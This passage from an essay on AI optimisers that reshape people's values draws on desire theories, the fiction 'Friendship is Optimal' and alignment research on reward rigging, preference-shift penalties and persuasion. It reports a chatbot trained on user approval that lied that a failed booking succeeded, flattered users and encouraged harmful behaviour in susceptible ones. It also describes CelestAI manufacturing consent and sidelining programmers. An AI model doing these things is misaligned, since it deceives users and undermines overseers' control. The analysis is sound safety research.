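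The table below applies both ways of counting to Cat, who wants company and has none. Each desire has a strength of 3. A frustrated desire counts as −3 here, whereas it counted as 0 in the earlier examples.

| What the optimiser does | Gain if satisfaction and frustration both count | Gain if only frustration counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Cat an extra desire and satisfies it | 3 | 0 |
| Finds Cat the company she wants | 6 | 3 |
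| Removes Cat's desire for company | 3 | 3 |
| Replaces it with a love of solitude, which is satisfied | 6 | 3 |

Fehige's antifrustrationism removes the reward for installing new desires. Creating and then satisfying Kate's desire for a red tree, or the addict's desire for a morning injection, adds no value. But deleting Cat's wish for company is worth as much as finding her a friend, whereas under the summative theory it was worth only half as much. If finding or keeping friends takes resources, an optimiser that follows antifrustrationism will prefer to delete the wish. It has no reason to give Cat a love of solitude afterwards, so she may end up wanting hardly anything.

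The view has other problems. It treats any life with a frustrated desire as a net loss, as does the rule that only subtracts points for a created mind's unmet wants. As Fehige acknowledges, the view also implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born. Dietz describes some reason to treat satisfaction and frustration alike. If giving someone a desire that will go unmet harms them, it seems natural that giving them one that will be met should benefit them.

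To stop the optimiser from gaining by deleting desires, we need a different reason for caring about them. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, a forum post, claims that interests give people reasons to satisfy them but no reason to create them. One could add that removing an interest doesn't satisfy it, so deleting Cat's desire for friends would not give her the friends she wanted.

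This counts against the optimiser only if Cat's wish still matters after she has lost it. Parfit's discussion of the dead gives some support for this. On one kind of desire theory, a man who wanted above all to be a good parent has a worse life if his mistakes ruin his children's lives after he dies. If his desire can still count when he no longer exists, it would be odd to ignore Cat's merely because somebody removed it.

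If every past desire kept its full weight for ever, most adults would have failed to get many things they once wanted, such as becoming an astronaut. A widow's wish for her husband's company would also count as much after she had come to terms with his death as it did before. Perhaps a desire should stop counting when a person outgrows it for reasons of their own, but not when somebody else removes it for convenience. That rule seems to me to fail for some therapies and some habits, and a theory would have to specify which reasons are a person's own.

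Whatever the answer, it shouldn't lead anyone to neglect Cat once she has changed. Dietz imagines someone hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, owning the book now benefits her, and a bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming would have done her a kindness by ordering a copy early. Dietz tries to capture this with a rule that a desire is ignored only by someone whose present choice determines whether it will exist. Under this rule, the optimiser couldn't count satisfying Cat's love of solitude as a reason to install it, but would have to respect that love once she had it.

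Dietz thinks the rule has serious drawbacks. Cat's level of well-being would depend on who was assessing it and when. Since Cat has no control over the change, she would have to regard her new satisfied desire as a benefit even before she acquired it, while the optimiser would have to regard the same desire as no benefit.

### Sour grapes

People also adjust their desires without AI. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for desires that people form in response to limited options. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum cited such preferences to argue against judging how well people live by how satisfied they are. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to want very little, and their contentment doesn't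 show that they have enough.

The altered Cat resembles the fox who decided he didn't want the grapes he couldn't reach, except that somebody else changed her mind and could perhaps have given her what she originally wanted. If contentment is weak evidence that a person is doing well when poverty produces it, it is even weaker evidence when the optimiser produces it to raise a score based on contentment.

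Later writers warn that this argument can be used to override people who know their own lives best. Elizabeth Barnes, for example, defends taking disabled people at their word when they say they are content with their bodies. An outsider who dismisses their contentment as adaptive may be assuming that disability is bad. The same caution applies to people who live alone, many of whom like it. An AI that treated every such preference as damage would annoy them and might endanger them.

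Dietz rejects a theory that gives no weight to desires with the wrong kind of cause, partly because satisfying such a desire still seems to help the person who has it. His objection suggests that we can fault the optimiser for installing Cat's love of solitude without permitting anyone to ignore what she wants now. For example, a neighbour who dragged her out every Saturday for the sake of her former self would also wrong her.

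### Which desires are worth satisfying

Forrester thinks desire theories need a standard for judging desires. A desire fits something worth wanting, just as fear fits something that could harm you. On this view, the better a desire fits its object, the more its satisfaction adds to well-being. Suppose someone leaves the desire machine with ten satisfied desires, each weighted at 0.1 for fit, and would otherwise have had three equally strong satisfied desires, each weighted at 0.9. Their total is 1 with the machine and 2.7 without it.

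This explains why it would be bad for Cat to want every injustice in the world, or to devote her life to counting tiles. It explains less well why wanting solitude would be bad for her, since solitude is a sensible thing to enjoy. Forrester also allows that what is worth wanting can depend on who wants it, since dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for a person. An optimiser that changed Cat's nature enough might therefore make solitude the right thing for her to want.

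An objective list theory gives a more direct reason to object to the change. Parfit says such a theory might count being manipulated and being deceived as bad for people, whatever they want. Cat would then have been harmed even if she never minds, and if friendship is on the list, she has also lost a good. But an optimiser could do better by this standard if it gave people a passion for mathematics and raising children. The results would count as benefits, and they might outweigh the harm of the manipulation.

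Parfit ends by combining the theories. He suggests that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and that neither having them nor wanting them is worth much alone. On this view, the altered Cat gets little of value from her solitude, even though she wants it. But changing what people want could help some of them a great deal. Someone who has loving friends and absorbing work but can't care about either, as may happen in a depression, already has half of what makes a life good. An AI that restored the person's desire for them would be changing what the person wants, but very few people would object if the person had asked for it.

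### All values have outside causes

The best defence of changing what people value starts from the fact that nobody chooses their first values. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers shape what people care about, mostly without asking. If Cat's wish for company came from her upbringing, it may seem arbitrary to protect it from an optimiser that would replace it with a wish that is easier to satisfy.

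Everyday changes in what people want can also benefit them. Heathwood describes someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it after the first meal. Dietz mentions a carefree teenager with no significant desires about the distant future. Continuing to live is surely good for the teenager, although it will mostly satisfy desires that don't exist yet. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people by changing their preferences to fit the facts. Helping an injured runner care about something other than running may be an example.

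These cases show that a new value can be good for someone, but not that its cause is irrelevant. All beliefs have outside causes too, but a belief that came from looking at the evidence is more likely to be true than one that came from hypnosis. Connie Rosati, whom Dietz quotes, similarly argues that what is good for a person has to suit her, whereas hypnosis or indoctrination alters the person to suit the thing.

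A parent who teaches a child to love music usually does so because music seems worth loving and the child seems likely to enjoy it, though parents sometimes choose badly, and some choose mainly for their own convenience. The optimiser chooses Cat's new value because it is easy to satisfy. If solitude also turned out to be good for her, that would be a coincidence. The defence therefore supports some changes an optimiser might make, but it gives no reason to expect the highest-scoring changes to be among them.

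A committed hedonist can reply that Cat is happy, and that the optimiser's motive doesn't make her any less so. This position is consistent, and thought experiments about an experience machine or a drug are unlikely to change the mind of anyone who holds it. But even if the change benefits Cat, that doesn't mean the optimiser may impose it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation would help. Dietz allows for reasons of this kind, such as respect for autonomy, but thinks they must be weighed against reasons to make people better off. He concedes that one ought to create satisfied desires if the gain in well-being is large enough, and an optimiser with a very long horizon could claim a very large gain for almost anyone.

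The size of the gain also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Making the lonely man content with an empty house may well be a kindness if he would otherwise spend ten years missing friends he can't have. It is much harder to defend if the widow two doors down would have been glad to know him. The optimiser decides whether to introduce them, so it can make the change look kinder by not doing so.

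## Rules meant to stop value manipulation, and how they fail

Telling an optimiser to change people only when the change would help them isn't enough, because it also controls what happens to them if they don't change. Designers could make it ask permission, restrict its methods, or rewrite its objective so that it gains nothing by changing people. All these rules need a standard that the optimiser can't influence, such as a person's agreement, a record of what they wanted, or an estimate of what they would have come to want. Many of them fail because the optimiser can influence that standard.

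### Consent and honesty in Equestria

According to TV Tropes, CelestAI may alter a person's mind only if the person wants this "at their fundamental level" and agrees to it in speech or writing. This is probably the rule most people would think of first.

Lars uploads, becomes a pony called Hoppy Times and has a miserable first month. He learns that CelestAI could have altered him to enjoy being a pony, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the alteration. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did. The rule protected Lars only at the moment of agreeing, so CelestAI was free to arrange the month before.

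The rule about uploading is even looser. CelestAI may not coerce anyone, but its programmed definition of coercion doesn't cover arranging events so that people choose to upload. Their consent doesn't have to be informed, and saying the right words is enough. TV Tropes suggests that while Lars drank a virtual beer, CelestAI injected alcohol into his bloodstream to make him easier to persuade.

Suppose the same rule protected Cat. Under a current-values objective, altering her lowers the score by 4 points once and raises it by 3 points a period compared with leaving her at home, so the total is higher from the second period. If she will ask for the change only after three wretched weekends, each scoring −2 instead of 0, the optimiser loses another 6 points and has to wait three periods for its gains. Altering her then gives a higher total from the seventh period. A rule that requires only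 a final yes makes manipulation less rewarding, but an optimiser with a long horizon will still manipulate.

A stricter rule would require the AI to explain its whole plan and get consent before acting. Lars would have refused on the first day. He might then have stayed a miserable pony for an extremely long time, because under this rule his first answer would override every later one.

Honesty rules have a similar gap. CelestAI must sometimes tell the truth, but it follows the rule's exact wording and chooses which truths to tell. A better rule would also forbid it to leave a false impression, which might have protected David from CelestAI's slanted lecture about dating. That rule would have done less for Lars, because he really was miserable and the alteration would help.

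### Arguments, exploits and word ladders

Once Lars has settled in, he spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex. Readers of the story disagree about whether CelestAI should try to make him want more, and about which methods it could legitimately use.

One side would let CelestAI tell Lars facts he doesn't know, point out conflicts among his wants and offer him new moral arguments, but not hum a tune that happens to trigger a fault in his brain and overwrite one of his wants. Giving Lars facts and arguments treats him as somebody who acts for reasons, so the person he becomes follows from the person he was. The tune would exploit a flaw to turn him into a person somebody else designed. On this view, an argument can work only through something Lars already cares about. If he has a settled way of life he approves of, and no fact or argument moves him, CelestAI has to leave him alone.

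The other side replies that no human mind is consistent enough for this protection to work. A sufficiently skilled persuader can exploit every inconsistency, one after another, to change a person's values step by step. The process resembles a word ladder, a puzzle in which each step changes one letter to make a new word. COLD becomes CORD, CARD, WARD and then WARM, which shares no letters with COLD. If an AI can get the same result as brainwashing through steps that each seem acceptable, a ban on brainwashing only delays that result. On this view, nobody can write a better ban, because it would have to define "hacking a mind" more precisely than anyone understands minds.

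The first side is right that the distinction can matter even if no natural boundary in the brain matches it. Lars's wish not to be hacked still counts even though CelestAI could delete it. But this doesn't give designers a test that a machine could apply, and it is hard to imagine anything still recognisably human whose mind has no inconsistencies to exploit.

The ladder argument shows that approving each step doesn't amount to approving the result. It doesn't show that a persuader can lead anyone to any values. Some people may have commitments that no single step can change, just as ALOOF has no neighbours in the puzzle. The method can still matter when the result is the same, because a person who is listening to arguments can stop, ask a friend or hear the other side, which makes some results less likely.

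A rule could judge the whole series of steps instead of each one separately. Before starting, the AI would have to tell Lars where it expects the conversations to lead, and he could refuse. This would stop the AI from leading him through planned steps to values he would have refused at the start, but it would also stop some changes he would have been glad of. People often come to love a kind of music, or a religion, that they could not have appreciated from a description. Someone who avoided every activity likely to reverse their preferences would be safe from manipulation but would miss many changes like these.

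A good teacher seems to differ from CelestAI in being able to accept several outcomes, including one in which the pupil disagrees. An optimiser with an influence incentive chooses each step to reach the outcome that scores highest. As long as the objective rewards that outcome, a rule restricting the optimiser's methods has to cover every disguised way of reaching it, so it would be safer to remove the reward.

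### Three envelopes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare three instructions to an AI about an envelope that contains its objective:

- Maximise what somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour's time.
- Maximise what somebody would have written in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the AI on.

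The first instruction is like an original-values objective. The AI can't change what somebody has already written, provided it follows the original text and not whatever the paper says now. But this instruction has the same reward lock-in problem, so designers might replace the envelope every year. An AI that counted its scores under future envelopes would then have a reason to influence what people write in them. An AI that counted only its score under the present envelope would have a reason to prevent the replacement.

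Under the second instruction, the AI can write its own objective. The third instruction is like scoring people by the values they would have developed without the AI. The AI can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

Armstrong and colleagues make the difference precise for an AI that learns its objective while acting on it. A *learning process*, in their sense, is a rule that takes the AI's complete history of actions and observations, *h*, and gives a probability to each possible reward function *R*. It is *unriggable* if the AI's choice of policy can't change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the AI discovers and doesn't create.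 In symbols, there must be probabilities P(*R* | μ) such that

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*),

where the sum covers all the possible environments.

In one example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

| What the child expects | If they ask their mother | If they ask their father | The learning process |
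|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chances | Even chances | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | Even chances | Even chances | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last case the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also takes 1 point off both reward functions. The child still asks her, for 9 points instead of 1, although both reward functions rank asking the father higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can be made to produce this kind of waste by some relabelling of its reward functions, after which the best policy is certain to give up reward, whichever function turns out to be the right one. No such relabelling exists for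 an unriggable process.

Unriggability is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance that its reward depends on white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The AI still swaps them, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

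Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but only a weaker result holds in the other direction. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible environments can be made large enough. The two processes lead to the same best behaviour, but the reward functions the second one learns may not match what people wanted. For the parents who answer independently, it assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two functions if they would disagree. Once the mother has said banker, these cases are equally likely, and they average out to the banker function alone.

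Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with the father on one side, the mother further away on the other, and a pile of money and a stethoscope nearby. Each move lost 0.1 points. The mother's answer was treated as correct. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual learner, which used the answer she would have given under a fixed default plan. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the ordinary learner avoided them, because it could count half of each reward function until it asked. It took the money, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1. The counterfactual learner fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

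An AI serving Cat could behave like the ordinary learner. If it suspects that she wants company, and solitude is easier to provide, it does better by never asking. Not asking doesn't change her values, so a rule against changing them wouldn't prevent this. The AI could also choose when to ask. After a noisy party, Cat might say she wants a quiet weekend, but after a week alone she might say the opposite. Choosing the day would then let the AI influence her answer, much like choosing which parent to ask.

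*Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the paper, gives an example with two guards, one honest and one who always lies. An AI is meant to learn whether people prefer cake or death, and must accept the honest guard's answer once it is certain which guard that is. If death is easier to provide and the honest guard is likely to say cake, the AI gains by never becoming fully certain which guard is honest. It could also use the delay to take control of the honest guard.

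A commenter on the post makes a more serious objection. Suppose the AI is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change this reward function, so the learning process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the AI has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. A current-values objective has the same problem. "Score each weekend by what Cat wants at the time" is one fixed rule, which the optimiser can satisfy perfectly by changing what Cat wants. Uninfluenceable learning stops the AI from changing the rule, but it protects Cat's values only if the rule treats them as a fact to discover that doesn't depend on what the AI does to her.

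There may not always be such a fact. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive rather than how many die, although the probabilities are identical. If Cat's answer depends on the wording and neither wording is neutral, asking her already influences her slightly. Armstrong and colleagues say that any process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and give up an easy way to correct their mistakes.

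### Short horizons and penalties for change

A simpler remedy is to make the optimiser count only the present period, so that it gains nothing later from changing people's values. But the same limit would stop it from letting Ann, Ben and Cat walk together until they came to enjoy it.

A system can also change people without planning to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes shifted with what a recommender showed them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one point, and one trained for short-term engagement pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With close to no recommendation, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

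They propose predicting these shifts before releasing a recommender and penalising the worrying ones. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. The model uses each user's history to estimate the preferences that would explain their next choice. To test a new recommender, they have the model simulate a choice, add it to the history, estimate the user's new preferences and repeat. In the simulation, these predictions were almost as accurate as ones made using the true rules by which tastes changed.

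The penalty also needs a standard for judging changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts*, a set of changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. Their preferred candidate is how preferences would develop if a recommender chose items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender. They also consider using people's initial preferences, but call this very crude because tastes also change naturally.

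They represent a user's preferences at time *t* and the item the user chooses as lists of numbers, *u*ₜ and *x*ₜ, and the item's value to the user as the product *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ. The distance from a safe shift is then the expected value of

Σ (*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ),

which compares how much users like what they get with how much they would have liked the same items if their preferences had developed safely. By a measure built on this idea, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. These figures come from simulated users, so they show that the method can work when the model of people is roughly right. They say little about how large the harmful shifts are on real platforms.

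How much protection the penalty gives depends on its weight. Suppose a designer subtracts λ (lambda) times the distance from the optimiser's score, and that without interference Ann, Ben and Cat would keep their present values. By their altered values, the arrangement with Ben and Cat changed is worth 9 a period, and by their unaltered values it is worth 5. The distance is therefore 4 a period, and the total becomes (9 − 4λ)*T* − 8. This is higher than the 5*T* from grouping when

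*T* > 2/(1 − λ).

With λ at 0.5, altering people's values scores higher after four periods, and with λ at 0.9, after twenty, so a partial penalty only delays the change. At λ = 1, the altered values cancel out and the optimiser scores people by the safe values alone, so it never gains by changing how they rate their weekends.

Setting λ above 1 as a precaution would be a mistake with this formula. At λ = 2, the score is twice Cat's rating by her safe values minus her rating by her present ones, so the optimiser could raise it by making her dislike weekends that her unaltered self would have enjoyed. Penalising the absolute difference between the two ratings would remove this incentive, but it would also lower the score when Cat unexpectedly came to enjoy something.

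The optimiser can't change what people would have wanted without it, but it may be able to influence the estimate of what that is. If earlier recommenders have already narrowed people's tastes, a model trained on those records may treat the narrowing as natural development. A random recommender isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose the items it can recommend. The estimate will probably also get worse with time. Once Cat has had the AI for twenty years, the Cat who never had it might live in another town with a different job and different friends. It would be hard to know what that Cat wants, and it isn't obvious why the real Cat should have to live by those preferences.

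### Ignoring gains that come through a changed mind

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the optimiser's reason to change people without telling it which values people should have. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a designer even to rank them.

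The method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a chain of arrows runs from the AI's action through Cat's values to the AI's reward, the AI may have a reason to control her values. A *path-specific objective* leaves out effects that travel along such chains. To score an action, the designer calculates what would happen if Cat's values developed as they would have under some default action, while the action had its usual effects on everything else.

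In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives 1 point. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and gets 10 points. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person were still on the path, which makes the short path worth nothing, so it takes the long one. If it makes random moves a tenth of the time and knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. The agent will therefore use a path that was cleared by accident, but it has no incentive to clear the path deliberately.

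Scoring people by their original values could still reward altering Cat so that she would turn Ben down and prevent the break-ups. A path-specific objective that treats Cat's values as delicate goes further, because it also calculates what she does from her unaltered values. In that calculation she still says yes to Ben and the break-ups continue, so at every horizon the optimiser scores only 4*T* − 4 for altering her, compared with 4*T* for leaving her alone.

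It can also avoid freezing people's values permanently. In the version that holds values fixed, each decision starts from the values people have at that moment. If Ann, Ben and Cat have come to like walking as a group of three, the optimiser can account for this in its next plan.

But an optimiser with no reason to change people may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called *stability*, which requires the delicate thing to withstand actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. Nobody knows how to prove that people's values are stable in this sense, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

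In their own test, they simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but the drift continued. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. A rival method moved recommenders between groups of users so that each would benefit less from the tastes it had created. This seemed to work at first because the moves slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

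So the word-ladder problem can arise even when nothing is trying to persuade the user. The system chooses each recommendation to suit the user's current tastes. That recommendation changes those tastes slightly, and the system chooses the next one to suit the changed tastes. The user may end up with tastes they would originally have rejected, even though no single recommendation was chosen to produce them. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the content a person currently finds most interesting might also happen to radicalise them.

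The designer must also decide what counts as delicate. If Cat's values count but her beliefs don't, the optimiser can still gain by deceiving her about a puppet. If everything in her mind counts, the optimiser gets no credit for teaching her anything, or for helping her care about life again during a depression, because those benefits also come through changes in her mind. The optimiser can't influence the standard within a decision as long as the default values don't depend on its action. But somebody has to choose the default and draw the diagram, and experiments generally can't measure these effects over several steps. Designers can calculate them in a simulation, but that again requires a good model of Cat.

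### Limits on how far people may change

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that using any AI for long will change what people want. The proposal lets the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through plans that meet five constraints. They call these constraints *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about how one's preferences may develop. The case of the altered Cat, who knows she is alone and wants nothing else, would satisfy most of them.

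| Constraint | What it limits | How the altered Cat fares |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict over time between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Passes, if she wants only solitude |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences | Passes, because the alteration makes her approve |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences depart from a baseline | Fails, unless the limits are generous |
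| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences | Passes, because she isn't mistaken |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the AI is unsure what she wants | May pass, because the AI is now sure |

The optimiser can directly influence the standards for coherence and endorsement. It can end a conflict between two of Cat's wants by deleting one, and it can supply the final preferences used to judge its work. It can also weaken the empowerment constraint by making her predictable, although Kanwal and Tran say the constraint should protect her ability to revise her beliefs and preferences as well as her outward options. Epistemic integrity is harder to evade. It covers more than a ban on lying, since a misleading selection of true statements can increase somebody's errors. But the optimiser could still correct only the mistakes that it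 benefits from correcting.

Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence, which limits both how far Cat's preferences may differ from the baseline at any time and the sum of those differences over all periods. The second limit addresses the word ladder, because many small steps in one direction add up even if each is acceptable.

Because the rule adds up the shift from the baseline in every period, a lasting change keeps using up the allowance. If the AI shifts Cat's preferences by 1 unit and the shift persists, an allowance of 10 lasts ten periods. Over *T* periods, an allowance of *B* permits a permanent shift of at most *B*/*T*. A longer horizon gives the AI more to gain from manipulation, but it also tightens this limit. Unfortunately, the limit is just as strict for a lasting love of jazz that Cat would not have acquired under the baseline.

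The formula can also miss large changes because it compares only Cat's expected preferences under the AI's plan with her expected preferences under the baseline. Suppose her taste for company, on a scale from −10 to 10, would naturally stay at 0. The AI could toss a coin to decide whether to turn her into a recluse at −10 or a lover of crowds at 10. Her expected taste would still be 0, so the plan would pass, although either result would transform her. Either version of Cat might be easier to satisfy than someone who wants a few particular friends. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average would detect this change.

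The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction. A designer who picks a more active baseline has to decide which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open, and describe the constraints as one possible set of moral choices.

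This means that the meta-preferences needn't be Cat's own. Asking her which changes she would accept seems more respectful, but it gives the AI a reason to influence her answer, just as it could install a global preference in favour of a craving. Asking her for a still higher preference, about how her meta-preferences may change, gives the AI another answer to influence. Recording her answer before the AI acts would prevent this, but would also hold her to it even if she later thought of something better.

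Kanwal and Tran do divide control of the system, letting the AI choose its actions while designers and institutions decide how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. If the AI can't choose the day it asks Cat what she wants, or the wording, it loses some easy ways to get a convenient answer. The arrangement depends on the AI being unable to influence the people who make those decisions, but in "Friendship is Optimal" it can influence them. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI persuades as many as it can of the programmers who know enough to build another AI to emigrate, and deletes the copies of Hanna's research that it finds online.

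## What trained AI systems have been found to do

CelestAI can talk its programmers into standing aside because it argues better than any human. Existing chatbots have also begun to persuade better than people do. But for the efficiency argument to hold, training would also have to reward the machine for changing people, and the machine would have to change them when it could have found them company instead. Researchers have measured persuasion in thousands of conversations with real people, but the clearest evidence about training comes from simulated users. None of the studies below let a system choose between manipulating people and bringing them together.

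### Fourteen minutes of argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. In the first experiment, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

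| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 points |

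The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged nearly 300 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. The groups of persuaders, human or AI, that made more claims generally changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when many of the partner's claims were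 false as when few were.

It is hard to say whether the AI manipulated anyone. It used facts and arguments, as an honest friend would. But someone who receives more than two claims a minute has little time to check them, and if false claims work as well as true ones, the persuasion can't depend much on how well the person weighs evidence. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, not the values behind them. A woman who comes to support a new housing policy may have changed her mind only about how to provide homes, and still want the same things for the people who need them.

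The changes mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 gave new ratings. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the AI's effect shrank by the same percentage each month for ten months, it lost about 17% a month and lasted less than six months on average.

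A change that wears off is much less useful to an optimiser than one that lasts a lifetime. It can still be worthwhile if it takes little effort, and this one takes fifteen minutes of text conversation. An optimiser might be able to renew the opinion every few months for as long as the person kept talking to it, though this experiment doesn't show whether repeated conversations would keep working.

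A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. If the AI had made people care more about children in need, they would presumably still have given more, so it seems more likely that the AI appealed effectively to values they already had.

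In all these experiments the researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results are evidence only of ability. Whether a system would use that ability without being told to depends on what its training rewards.

### Training on approval

Researchers first studied the effect of such rewards in recommender systems. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues described *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a learning system changes the data it later receives, for instance by changing its users' tastes. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh then simulated recommenders that gain by changing their users' tastes, as did Carroll and colleagues. These simulations show that an ordinary learning method can learn to influence users when doing so increases its reward, but they don't show how much real people's tastes would change.

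Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this question in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every situation they gave it. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the ones users approved of and fewer like the ones they disliked, then repeated the process with the retrained chatbot.

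They tried this in four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again, and approved of replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to offer practical advice.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error. They disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
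- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the chatbot higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Only the advice about smoking comes close to value manipulation, because the chatbot influences what the user does now to get better ratings from them later. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. The therapy users and the political users already wanted what the chatbot endorsed, and the chatbot lied about the booking. So training for approval mostly produced flattery and deception, which earn approval at once and don't require anyone's values to change.

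The efficiency argument tends to overlook flattery. An AI rewarded according to the lonely man's ratings may earn higher ones by telling him every evening that he is fascinating and that his neighbours are missing out. Until he notices that he is still alone, this takes less effort than changing what he wants or finding him company.

The conversations, however, lasted only one or two exchanges, which left little time for slower methods. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly beyond what they saw with one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method, so the result is poor evidence that longer horizons are safe.

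### The susceptible two per cent

Most real people would not thank a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give everyone else sensible advice. The result was similar when the notes distinguished the two groups without describing anyone as gullible.

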